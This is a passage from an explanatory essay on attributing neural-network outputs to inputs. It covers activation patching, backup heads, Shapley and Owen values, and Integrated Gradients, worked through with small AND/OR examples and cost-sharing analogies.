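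A later method, from Chen, Cai and colleagues' *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024), aims to separate features that ordinary tests score equally. The paper describes a model that outputs 1 if x₁ − x₂ is greater than 1, and ignores x₃. With an input of (1, 1, 1) and a reference of zeros, the output is 0 whichever features the analyst replaces. Both x₁ and x₃ therefore score 0, although the model uses x₁. A different reference would also have shown that the model uses x₂, since replacing x₂ with −1 changes the output to 1.

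Their method, FANS, looks at inputs near the actual one and asks two questions about each feature or group of features:

- When altering it changed the prediction, would altering the other features instead have left the prediction unchanged?
- When altering the other features left the prediction unchanged, would altering this one have changed it?

The first answer gives a probability of necessity and the second a probability of sufficiency. FANS combines them into a single score, weighting each by how often its starting condition occurs. It then maximises this score by adjusting the neighbourhood size and what counts as a change.

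"Necessity" here means being necessary for the *change* in the prediction, which gives an odd result for jointly necessary inputs. At (1, 1), altering a changes the AND function's prediction, but altering b instead would have changed it too. If altering a feature always meant setting it to 0, a's probability of necessity would therefore be zero, although a was necessary for the output. FANS avoids this extreme by altering each selected feature only half the time. It outperformed existing methods on six benchmarks, but its combined score does not show whether two inputs worked like AND or like OR.

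### The same tests inside a network

Researchers also test the units inside a network by removing or keeping them. In *activation patching*, they run a model on two similar prompts, save the activations (the values of its internal components), and copy some of them from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying a component's activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, the component probably carries information about the landmark.

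The clean prompt produces the behaviour to explain, and the corrupted prompt serves as the reference. *Noising*, a removal test, copies a corrupted activation into the clean run. *Denoising*, a keeping test, copies a clean activation into the corrupted run. If a component needs signals from both A and B, noising either one stops the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it. If either signal is enough, denoising one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect. Noising therefore finds the parts of an AND, and denoising finds the parts of an OR. A figure caption in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reverses this pairing, but the results for min(a, b) and max(a, b) agree with Heimersheim and Nanda.

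Unlike inputs, later internal components depend on earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a language model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head, a component that moves information between words, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects everything before it. A component that restores the behaviour by itself may therefore depend on several jointly necessary parts earlier in the network.

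The corrupted prompt also determines what the tests can find. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks which country Joe Biden leads, patching can find components that distinguish the two people. It won't find components that represent that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing in both runs, but they may be just as necessary.

Some researchers use zeros or average activations as the reference instead. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers activations from another prompt, citing the argument that zeros and averages take a model too far from states it could reach. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that copied activations can also cause problems, because a clean value may be incompatible with the corrupted context around it. It recommends also patching unrelated components as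 a control.

### Backups and redundant components

Removal misses redundant components, and networks may contain many of them. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, distinguishes overdetermination from preemption. In preemption, one component produces the effect and keeps a second from contributing, but the second takes over if the first is removed. Mueller recommends both removing active components and activating inactive ones.

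Researchers had already found preemption in language models. GPT-2 small, an early model from OpenAI, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the name to the answer, and if researchers disable them, backup heads partly take over the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of another model in which this kind of compensation offset about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a component that had contributed 10 units would lower the output by only 3.

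Noising and denoising would both miss a backup that is completely inactive in the clean run. Removing it changes nothing, and copying its clean activation into the corrupted run leaves it inactive there. The analyst has to disable the main component first and then look for others that have become important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this method to find backup heads in GPT-2 small that single removals miss. Adding the eight highest-ranked heads to an incomplete account of how the model chooses the name restored the missing response. As a check, the researchers compared disabling these heads with disabling the known backups, because a large fall in performance can also result from disrupting unrelated parts of the model.

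Overdetermination was harder to establish. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and suspected that several components with the same effect usually add to one another. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, then used noising and denoising together to sort the connections in GPT-2 small into three types:

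| Found by noising | Found by denoising | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND |
| No | Yes | OR |
| Yes | Yes | ADDER: the contributions add up |

In the task with Mary and John, AND connections usually came from components with different functions, while OR connections almost always came from components with the same function. This makes sense if the AND parts do different necessary jobs and the OR parts can replace one another. The researchers also found that removing one OR connection had little effect on the output. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, since they had classified connections as OR partly because noising did not identify them.

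The classification also depends on the threshold the researchers set for counting a connection as important. If noising selects many more connections than denoising, some ADDER connections end up in the AND group, so the researchers make both methods select the same number. But the scheme still relies on every group of connections being one of the three types. A component that needs any two of three signals would not appear in the table, because neither test finds its parts. A component that responds only to an odd number of signals would count as an ADDER, although the effects of its signals are not additive.

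*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent self-repair comes from heads that already act as counterweights to others in the undisturbed model. Suppose one head adds 10 to the output and another responds by subtracting 4, for a total of 6. Removing the first head also stops the second from subtracting, so the output falls by 6 rather than 10. A true backup that added 4 after the removal would produce the same fall of 6, from 10 to 4. Denoising can distinguish the two cases. Copying the second head's clean activation into a corrupted run lowers the output by 4 if the head is a counterweight, but changes nothing if it is a backup that was silent in the clean run.

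## Dividing the credit with the Shapley value

If tests show that an output needed several inputs together, an analyst may still want one number for each input. A popular choice is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to measure what taking part in a cooperative game is worth to each player. In these games, players can form groups, called coalitions, and share what the group earns.

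Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a player's value as an "unbiased measure of his expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The calculation starts from a function v(S), the amount a coalition S can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. The theory assumes that all players measure their winnings on the same scale and can transfer them freely, as with money.

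One of Shapley's examples is a market in which some players own a left glove and others own a right glove. A pair sells for $1, and a single glove is worth nothing. With one owner of each kind, each player's Shapley value is 50 cents. With one left glove and two right gloves, the left glove's owner gets about 67 cents and the right gloves' owners get about 17 cents each. Under competitive prices the right gloves would be worth nothing because there are too many, but the Shapley value gives their owners some credit for their bargaining power.

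The hospital with one surgeon and two nurses has the same structure, because an operation needs the surgeon and either nurse. The surgeon's marginal product was ten operations and each nurse's was zero, but the Shapley value credits the surgeon with about 6.7 operations and each nurse with about 1.7.

### The formula and the four axioms

The value is a player's marginal contribution averaged over all possible orders of adding the players. For n players, this gives player i

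φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that do not contain i

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which the players before i are exactly the members of S. The second is what i adds to S.

The two-input unit, max(0, 2a + b − 2), has only two orders. With the input at (1, 1) and the reference at (0, 0), they give:

| Order | a adds | b adds |
|---|---|---|
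| a first, then b | 0 | 1 |
| b first, then a | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Shapley also showed that this is the only rule that meets certain conditions, or axioms. Textbooks usually list four:

- **Efficiency.** This is another name for completeness: the shares add up to the whole amount.
- **Symmetry.** Two players who would add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get equal shares.
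- **Null player.** A player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- **Additivity.** If a game is the sum of two others, a player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

Researchers later replaced the players with features. Statisticians first used the value to divide a regression's explained variance among its predictors, according to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Kumar and colleagues. Later methods, including SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee in 2017, divided single predictions. In SHAP, the model's value function replaces v(S), so the scores also depend on the reference.

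### Why each joint effect splits equally

The Shapley value treats joint effects in a very simple way. To see this, measure every output as a change from the reference, so that v(none) is 0. Since the Harsanyi dividend d(S) is v(S) minus the dividends of the smaller sets inside S, adding those back gives

v(S) = sum of d(T) over all non-empty sets T inside S

Every value function is therefore a sum of joint effects, if we count an input's solo effect as the joint effect of a one-member set.

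Now add the inputs one at a time. The joint effect of a set T appears when its last member arrives, so in that order the last member gets all of d(T). In a random order, each member of T is equally likely to come last. On average, each member therefore gets an equal part of d(T), and input i gets

φᵢ = sum of d(T)/|T| over all sets T that contain i

The axioms lead to the same formula. If a function's only joint effect is that of T, inputs outside T never change the output, so they get nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, which add up to d(T) by efficiency. By additivity, an input's share for any function is the sum of its shares of the function's joint effects. This also proves that no other rule meets all four axioms.

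*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2025) proves a version of this result that sorts joint effects into AND and OR types. Its example is the sentence "It was raining cats and dogs outside". If a language model recognises the idiom only when "raining", "cats", "and" and "dogs" are all present, each of the four words, including "and", gets a quarter of the effect.

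For the larger network max(0, 2a + b − 2) + 3c + d, with all inputs at 1, the formula gives 3 to c, 1 to d, and 1/2 each to a and b. For the two-input unit at (2, 3), where a alone produced 2, b alone produced 1 and their joint effect was 2, it gives 3 to a and 2 to b. In both cases, the formula credits each input with what it produces alone and splits the joint effect equally between a and b.

With a single reference, then, the Shapley value never favours one input over another when their effect is purely joint. In the fire with common oxygen and a rare spark, the values were 0.055 and 0.855 because averaging over a population gives each input a separate effect, 0.01 for oxygen and 0.81 for the spark. The remaining 0.09 is a joint effect, which the Shapley value splits equally between them.

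Because the value combines separate and joint effects, very different functions can produce the same scores:

| Function | Effect of a alone | Effect of b alone | Joint effect | Shapley value of each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

As with the two assassins, the score does not show what removing one input would do.

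Unequal scores can be just as ambiguous. Suppose one model outputs 1 when c is on and at least one of a and b is also on, as in the hospital example. Another outputs 1 when c is on or when a and b are both on. With all three inputs on, both models give c a Shapley value of 2/3 and a and b 1/6 each. Removing c changes the first model's output to 0 but has no effect on the second's. Having c on by itself is enough to produce an output of 1 only in the second model.

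### How symmetry settles the split

Efficiency allows any split of the form (s, 1 − s) for the two-input unit. The null-player axiom does not rule out any of these splits, since both inputs can change the output. Symmetry makes s equal to 1/2.

We can see how much depends on symmetry by letting some orders count more than others. Suppose input a comes last with probability w. The last input added to an AND function gets all the credit, so the split is (w, 1 − w). Any w from 0 to 1 gives a rule that meets the other three axioms:

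- In either order, the amounts that the inputs add sum to the total change, so their weighted average does too.
- An input that never changes the output adds nothing in either order.
- What an input adds to the sum of two functions is what it adds to the first plus what it adds to the second.

With w = 1, input a gets all the credit. With w = 2/3, the split is (2/3, 1/3), the same as Integrated Gradients gives for this unit. Game theorists call rules that favour some players in this way weighted Shapley values, the subject of Kalai and Samet's *On Weighted Shapley Values* (1987).

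A weight also doesn't measure importance consistently across functions. In an OR function, the first input to arrive produces the whole output, so the split becomes (1 − w, w). With w = 2/3, input a gets twice as much credit as b when the output needs both inputs, but half as much when either is enough.

Symmetry applies to the two-input unit even though the unit multiplies a by 2 and b by 1. The axiom concerns the value function, which depends only on the unit's outputs at the four corners, and exchanging a and b leaves those outputs unchanged. The unit responds differently to halving a than to halving b, but the calculation doesn't use its outputs at (0.5, 1) or (1, 0.5).

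Kumar and colleagues criticize additivity instead. They quote a game theory textbook in which Osborne and Rubinstein call this axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two", partly because it isn't very clear what the sum of two games means. Without additivity, we could divide the total equally among all the inputs that make any difference. For 3c + d, this rule would give 2 to each input instead of 3 to c and 1 to d.

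So additivity matters for keeping separate contributions apart. Efficiency and symmetry are enough to divide a purely joint product between two inputs as (1/2, 1/2), so the case for that split depends on symmetry but not on additivity.

### Letting causes come first

One way to replace symmetry is to let causal relationships between features determine the order. Kumar and colleagues describe *asymmetric Shapley values*, a proposal by Frye and colleagues (2019) that averages over only some orders, such as those in which causes come before their effects. Frye and colleagues suggest that if one feature completely determines another, an analyst may want to give all the importance to the first. The method does not need a full causal diagram, because it can average over every order consistent with what the analyst knows.

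This is less arbitrary than picking w, since a causal order can be true or false. But it doesn't determine which input gets the credit. Suppose an igniter produces a spark whenever the oxygen line is open and never otherwise, and the line is open half the time. A model outputs 1 if it receives signals for both. In a case with both, adding oxygen first, as the causal order requires, gives these results:

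| Value function | Credit to oxygen | Credit to the spark |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, learning each feature in turn | 1/2 | 0 |
| Interventional, setting each feature in turn | 0 | 1/2 |
| Fixed reference with neither present | 0 | 1 |

Under the conditional rule, once we learn that there is oxygen, we know that there is also a spark, so the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1 at that step. Under the other two rules, adding oxygen does not add a spark, and the output rises only when the spark is added. The causal order is the same in all three rows, but all the credit goes to the cause (oxygen) in the first row and to the effect (the spark) in the other two.

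The conditional version can suit an auditor who suspects that a lender's program uses postcodes in place of ethnicity. Putting ethnicity before postcode credits ethnicity with its influence on where applicants live. If the auditor wanted to know how the program combined the two entries, however, they would be imposing that order themselves, because the program receives both together.

Causal order also doesn't help when neither feature affects the other. Both orders are then allowed, so with a fixed reference, two jointly necessary inputs again get 1/2 each. Kumar and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that the results are so sensitive to the analyst's prior knowledge. With the fixed reference in the table, an analyst who discovers that oxygen affects the spark would change the split from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1), even though the model has not changed.

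### How many inputs count as one

Equal division among inputs also depends on how many inputs there are. Suppose a form stores b as two fields, b₁ and b₂, and the program calculates b from them before passing it to the two-input unit. All the fields are at 1 and the reference is all zeros. The result depends on how the program combines the fields:

| Calculation of b | Share of a | Share of b₁ | Share of b₂ | Total for b |
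|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(b₁, b₂): both fields needed | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| (b₁ + b₂)/2: the average | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| max(b₁, b₂): either field enough | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

If the program needs both fields, the output has a single joint effect with three members, so b's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With ten necessary fields, the total would be 10/11. If the second field is a backup copy, b's total falls to 1/3. In every case, the unit receives b = 1 and does the same thing with it.

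The same problem arises in text, because many language models split words into smaller pieces. If "raining" is one of the four words needed for the idiom, it gets 1/4 of the effect. If the software splits it into "rain" and "-ing" and the model needs all five pieces, those two pieces together get 2/5.

Kumar and colleagues show that duplicated features change the scores under the conditional rule as well. In their example, a third feature C always has the same value as B, so for every real case the model is equivalent to one that uses only A and B. They derive these formulas for the Shapley values:

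| | With A and B only | With A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | ½ (A's effect alone) + ½ (A's effect after B) | ⅓ (A's effect alone) + ⅔ (A's effect after B) |
| B | ½ (B's effect alone) + ½ (B's effect after A) | ⅓ (B's effect alone) + ⅙ (B's effect after A) |

Suppose a model outputs 1 only when features A and B are both on, and each is on half the time, independently. The average output is then 1/4. When both are on, either feature raises the expected output by 1/4 if it is added first and by 1/2 if it is added second, so each gets the average, 0.375. Adding a third feature, C, that always matches B raises A's score to 0.417 and lowers B's to 0.167, and C gets the same score as B. If B is a protected characteristic such as ethnicity and C is a harmless-looking field, an auditor could more than halve ethnicity's score by counting C as a separate feature.

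Shapley considered a model of farming in which the players are many small landowners who pool their land and labour. Their values hardly change if each owner splits into several smaller ones with the same total land and labour. This result requires each player to be small compared with the whole before the split. Jointly necessary inputs are never small in this sense, even if they look minor on the form.

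Another of his models has one landowner and several peasants, so the Shapley value gives an answer to Mill's question about land and labour. Suppose there are four peasants and each adds ten sacks of corn to the harvest, provided there is land to work. The landowner gets 20 of the 40 sacks and each peasant gets 5. If the peasants count as one household, the landowner and the household still get 20 sacks each. But suppose the same harvest needs all four peasants, so that three would produce nothing. The landowner then gets 8 sacks, a fifth of the harvest, if the peasants count separately, and 20 sacks, half of it, if they count as one household.

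### Scores for groups of inputs

Zheng and colleagues study this kind of conflict between a group's score and its members' scores. They give a group a share of every joint effect that includes all its members, equal to the fraction of the effect's members that belong to the group. In their example, "rain" and "-ing" together get 2/5 of a joint effect with five members. A group's score differs from the sum of its members' individual Shapley values only because of joint effects that include some of the group but not all of it.

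They use the same idea to test whether a network treats a group of inputs as a unit. They weight each joint effect that involves any of the group's members by the fraction of its inputs that belong to the group. One of their measures, Q, is the share of the weighted total that comes from effects that include the whole group. Q ranges from 0 to 1, and a high score means that the members mostly work together.

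For a fair test of the measure, they trained networks to reproduce 20 functions whose joint effects they already knew. Groups that always appeared together in these functions had an average Q of 0.948. Groups that appeared together only some of the time averaged 0.590, and those that never did averaged 0.013.

They then examined two language models, BERT-large and LLaMA, that they had trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. The phrase "mesmerizing performances" had a Q of about 0.74 in both. The words "rivaling blair", which cut across the film title "Blair Witch", scored 0.425 in BERT-large. These results match how a person would group the words, but individual examples are weak evidence of how often the method would do so.

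In a third experiment, the researchers scored groups of stones in the Go-playing program KataGo. Calculating joint effects takes so many runs that they had to limit each analysis to ten stones chosen by professional players and treat the rest of the board as fixed. Some groups were patterns already known to players, and others came from the strongest joint effects in the network. The scores show which patterns shift the network's evaluation in White's favour, and the researchers suggest that players could learn from them.

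The method explains one kind of conflict, but its scores still depend on whether the form stores b as one field or two. When the output needs a, b₁ and b₂, the only joint effect involves all three. The group formula therefore gives {b₁, b₂} a score of 2/3, which equals the sum of its members' scores, so there is no conflict. But merging the two fields into one input and recalculating the Shapley value gives that input 1/2. Q equals 1 for every pair of the three inputs, so it does not favour grouping b₁ with b₂.

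The Owen value, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, is a more direct remedy. The analyst first assigns the inputs to groups. The rule then averages only over orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. With b₁ and b₂ as a group, four of the six orders remain:

| Order | Last to arrive |
|---|---|
| a, b₁, b₂ | b₂ |
| a, b₂, b₁ | b₁ |
| b₁, b₂, a | a |
| b₂, b₁, a | a |

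If all three fields are necessary, the last to arrive gets the credit, so a gets 1/2 and b's two fields get 1/4 each. The total for b is again 1/2, however many fields the form uses for it. The total is also 1/2 if either of b's two fields is enough.

The analyst still has to say which fields belong together. Grouping a with b₁ instead would give b₂ half the credit. For a form, there may be a good way to group the fields, because the designer knows that two of them record the same fact. For an image, it is much harder to say whether the pixels of a dog's ear belong with the rest of its head or in their own group.

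### Fairness between players and facts about a network

The best argument for equal shares is that nothing in the value function distinguishes jointly necessary inputs. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, the symmetry axiom requires that if we exchange the players' names, their shares change places. Exchanging the names a and b in an AND function produces the same function, so if someone gives 0.7 to a and 0.3 to b, the extra credit depends only on which input we call a. Anyone who wants unequal shares therefore has to point to a difference between the inputs that the value function leaves out.

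This is a good reason not to favour a or b, but equal treatment alone does not imply a score of 1/2 each. Removing one input at a time gives both inputs a score of 1, and keeping one at a time gives both 0, so these methods also treat the inputs equally. A score of 1/2 each also requires efficiency.

In a game, the shares should add up to the total because the players are dividing a fixed amount of money. In *The Shapley Value*, slides for a course on game theory, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham consider a case in which every player is essential, so each player's marginal contribution is the whole amount. There is not enough money to pay everyone that much, so the players need some way of weighting their claims. If two people have $1 to divide and neither has a stronger claim, 50 cents each is a sensible answer.

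A network's inputs do not receive its output as payment, so the effects of removing each input don't have to add up to the output. It can be true both that removing a lowers the output by 1 and that removing b lowers it by 1. Shapley called his division of the harvest a "fair division" solution. Fairness gives landowners and peasants, who can own things and refuse to cooperate, a reason to accept the division, but it is not evidence that half the harvest came from the land.

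Kumar and colleagues make a related objection, that a good solution to a problem in game theory need not be a good measure of a feature's importance. They consider a model that multiplies its inputs, which vary independently and average zero. The average output is zero until every input is fixed at its actual value, so the inputs always get equal Shapley values, whatever their sizes. If the inputs are 10, 0.1 and 2, the output is 2 and each gets 2/3. Yet adding 0.1 to the first input raises the output only to 2.02, while adding 0.1 to the second doubles it to 4. The equal scores don't show which small change would have the largest effect.

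They also question whether equal division matches what people look for in an explanation. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. Lipton prefers to explain the long wings by the temperature, because the beetle needed it, while either mutation could have replaced the other. For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley value partly matches this preference, giving 2/3 to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation. But for a beetle with only one mutation, it gives 1/2 each to the temperature and the mutation, although Lipton would still name the temperature.

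There is some evidence that users misread such scores. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues (2020) in which many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use. Another study they cite found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Better training might help people use the scores, but it would not turn an equal share of a joint effect into a separate contribution.

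The Shapley value still correctly measures an input's average marginal contribution to the network's output. But for the two-input unit, a gets 1/2 because it comes last in one of the two possible orders. The unit receives both inputs at the same time, so neither order describes how it produced its output.

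## Dividing the credit with gradients and paths

Unlike the Shapley value, gradient-based methods take into account that the two-input unit responds more strongly to a than to b between the corners.

### Slopes and small changes

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay the same. At (1, 1), the unit max(0, 2a + b − 2) has a slope of 2 for a and 1 for b. Reducing one input while leaving the other at 1 has these effects:

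| Reduction | Output after reducing a | Output after reducing b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

For reductions of up to 0.5, cutting a lowers the output twice as much as cutting b by the same amount. But removing a completely has the same effect as removing b completely. The gradient therefore accurately predicts the effects of small changes but not of removal.

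Gradient times input gave 2 to a and 1 to b, a total of three times the output, because it uses the slopes at (1, 1) as if they held down to (0, 0). If they did, the output at (0, 0) would be −2, and the rise from −2 to 1 would be 3. But the unit is flat below its threshold, so it outputs 0 there.

Products cause the same trouble. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) describes a firm that buys a good from abroad. Its spending is the amount times the price times the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by its slope at the end gives 18, 82.5 and 30. These add up to 130.5, but spending rose by only 86. The error could matter if the firm used these figures to set bonuses for the department that controls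 the amount and the one that negotiates the price.

Slopes can also miss a contribution entirely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the slope is 0 and the input gets no credit, although only that input could have raised the output.

### Adding up the slope along a line

Integrated Gradients avoids both errors by measuring the slopes all the way from the reference to the actual input. For an input x and a reference r, the attribution of feature i is

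IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + t(x − r)) dt

The integral is the average slope for feature i along the straight line from r to x. For the two-input unit, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (t, t), with t going from 0 to 1.
2. At each point, the sum before the threshold is 2t + t − 2 = 3t − 2, which is positive only when t is above 2/3.
3. On the first two thirds of the line, the unit is off and both slopes are 0.
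4. On the last third, the slopes are 2 and 1, so the averages over the whole line are 2/3 and 1/3.
5. Each input rises by 1, so a gets 2/3 and b gets 1/3.

The attributions add up to the output because each small step along the line changes the output by the slope for a times the step in a, plus the slope for b times the step in b. Adding up all the steps gives the whole change. For the importing firm, the same calculation assigns about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, a total of 86.

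Software approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough. With 20 points, seven lie beyond the unit's threshold, so a gets 0.70 and b gets 0.35, for a total of 1.05 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this total and using more points if it is too far off.

### Where the path crosses the threshold

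The straight line is only one path from the reference to the input. Each of the two orders behind the Shapley value is another. Raising a fully before b gives b all the credit, and the reverse order gives it all to a.

If the path never lowers an input, the split for this unit depends only on where the path crosses the threshold. The threshold is the line 2a + b = 2, which runs from (1/2, 1) to (1, 0). The output is 0 until the path reaches that line. After that, each input's credit is its slope times its remaining increase.

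| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Crosses the threshold at | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a first, then b | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Straight to (3/4, 1/2), then straight to (1, 1) | (3/4, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Straight line | (2/3, 2/3) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| b first, then a | (1/2, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The Shapley value is the average of the first and last rows. Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, connect it with the straight line by breaking each input's change into small steps and calculating a Shapley value for the steps. If a and b each rise in two half-steps, there are six possible orders:

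| Order of the half-steps | a adds | b adds |
|---|---|---|
| a, a, b, b | 0 | 1 |
| a, b, a, b | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a, b, b, a | 1 | 0 |
| b, a, a, b | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b, a, b, a | 1 | 0 |
| b, b, a, a | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/3 |

With one step per input, the result is the ordinary Shapley value, which gives each input 1/2. When the steps are very small, most orders stay close to the straight line, and for smooth functions the average approaches Integrated Gradients. This unit isn't smooth, but two steps per input already give 2/3 and 1/3.

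Sun and Sundararajan show that the two methods differ because Integrated Gradients divides a joint effect according to where it arises between the corners, while the Shapley value splits it equally wherever it arises. Integrated Gradients gives input a the part that arises where a is further along than b, and gives b the part that arises where b is further along. In the two-input unit, the joint effect arises evenly along the threshold. The straight path crosses the threshold at a point that leaves two thirds of it on a's side, so a gets two thirds of the joint effect and b gets one third.

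They also prove that the methods agree for every input and reference only if the function is a sum of terms that are each either a function of a single input or a product in which no input is raised to a power. The product *ab* has this form, but the two-input unit does not.

Belahcen and Mussard object that an equal split hides whether a feature makes an interaction possible early on or benefits from it only after other features have changed. This is useful information about the function if intermediate inputs mean something. But suppose a and b are boxes on a form, which an applicant either ticks or leaves blank. Consider the units

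max(0, wa + b − w), for any w of at least 1

These units all output 1 when both boxes are ticked and 0 otherwise, so they give the same output as each other on every possible form. Yet under Integrated Gradients, the share of credit for a is w/(w + 1), which is 1/2 when w is 1, 2/3 when w is 2 and 9/10 when w is 9. The extra credit for a reflects how the unit would respond to partly ticked boxes, which nobody can submit.

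### Functions without a usable slope

If a lender turns the two-input unit's output into a yes-or-no decision, the slope of the decision is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Adding up the slopes would give both inputs no credit. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (*Generalized Integrated Gradients*, 2019) point out that many credit-scoring models have this problem because they combine decision trees, whose output stays constant and then jumps. They propose extending Integrated Gradients to such models.

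The function for the forest fire that needs both lightning and a match is min(lightning, match). It has a corner wherever the two inputs are equal, so its slopes are undefined there, and the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on those points. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) note the same problem for max(x₁, x₂) in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

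Moving the input slightly removes the problem, but the answer then depends on the direction of the move. The lightning gets all the credit at (1, 1.01), and the match gets all of it at (1.01, 1).

Even the way a programmer writes the function can matter. These two formulas both give the smaller of a and b:

- b − max(0, b − a)
- a − max(0, a − b)

If the software takes the slope of max(0, z) to be 0 at z = 0, the first formula gives all the credit to b and the second gives it all to a. Sundararajan and colleagues require networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions, a condition they call *implementation invariance*. Integrated Gradients meets this condition only where the slopes exist.

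### Recording an input differently

Suppose a program values a square plot of land at a × b², where a is the price per square metre and b is the side length. Along the straight line from a reference of (0, 0) to the input (1, 1), a and b both equal t. The slope for a is b² = t², which averages 1/3, and the slope for b is 2ab = 2t², which averages 2/3. The side length therefore gets twice as much credit as the price.

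Now suppose the form asks for the area, c = b², instead of the side length. The program then calculates a × c, and each input gets half. For a plot with sides of 20 metres at $100 per square metre, the results are:

| What the form records | Value of the plot | Credit to the price | Credit to the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side length, 20 m | $40,000 | $13,333 | $26,667 |
| Area, 400 m² | $40,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

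The results differ because a path that is straight in price and side length is curved in price and area. When the side length reaches half its final value, the plot has only a quarter of its final area. The path therefore depends on how we record the input.

Changing the units makes no difference if the conversion only multiplies by a constant and adds another, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The Shapley value is more robust. It gives each input $20,000 in both rows, and Sun and Sundararajan note that it stays the same under any recoding that preserves the order of an input's values. But splitting one input into several does change it, as happened with the forms that stored b in two fields.

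Lundstrom and Razaviyayn regard Integrated Gradients' sensitivity to powers as an advantage. They consider x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂, with both inputs 2 units above the reference. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit, a split they call naive given the function's structure. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101, because the function multiplies by x₁ a hundred times and by x₂ once. But if the function had taken x₁¹⁰⁰ as a single input, Integrated Gradients would have given that input one half.

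A defender can reply that the program in the first row does receive a side length, and that the analyst is explaining what this program does with its inputs. That is reasonable for one program, but it means that attribution scores aren't comparable between a lender that asks for the side length and one that asks for the area.

### From sharing costs to explaining networks

The method behind Integrated Gradients comes from economics. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published it in 1974, and economists used it to divide a project's cost among participants with different demands. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2017. In cost sharing, completeness ensures that the shares add up to the total cost.

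One principle from cost sharing is *proportionality*. If the cost depends only on the total demand, each participant should pay in proportion to their own demand. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of investors whose return depends only on the total invested, but admit that the principle seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models.

In Suzy and Timmy's tank, if the pump's output is max(0, total − 9), Suzy's seven gallons and Timmy's three are jointly necessary for the output of 1. Integrated Gradients gives Suzy 0.7 and Timmy 0.3, in proportion to their water, while the Shapley value gives each of them 1/2. Under proportionality, each person's share of the water therefore counts as their share of the pump's output.

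Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that Integrated Gradients was unique in two respects. First, they read a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman as showing that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness and implementation invariance, give nothing to inputs the function ignores, and are *linear*. Linearity extends the additivity axiom to weighted sums. Second, they argued that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs with identical roles and values.

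Other researchers found counterexamples to both claims. We can build one for the first claim from the two-input unit. The b-first path gives (1, 0) and the a-first path gives (0, 1). Doubling the b-first scores and subtracting the a-first scores gives (2, −1). This rule satisfies all the conditions because both paths do, but it gives b a negative score even though raising b never lowers the output.

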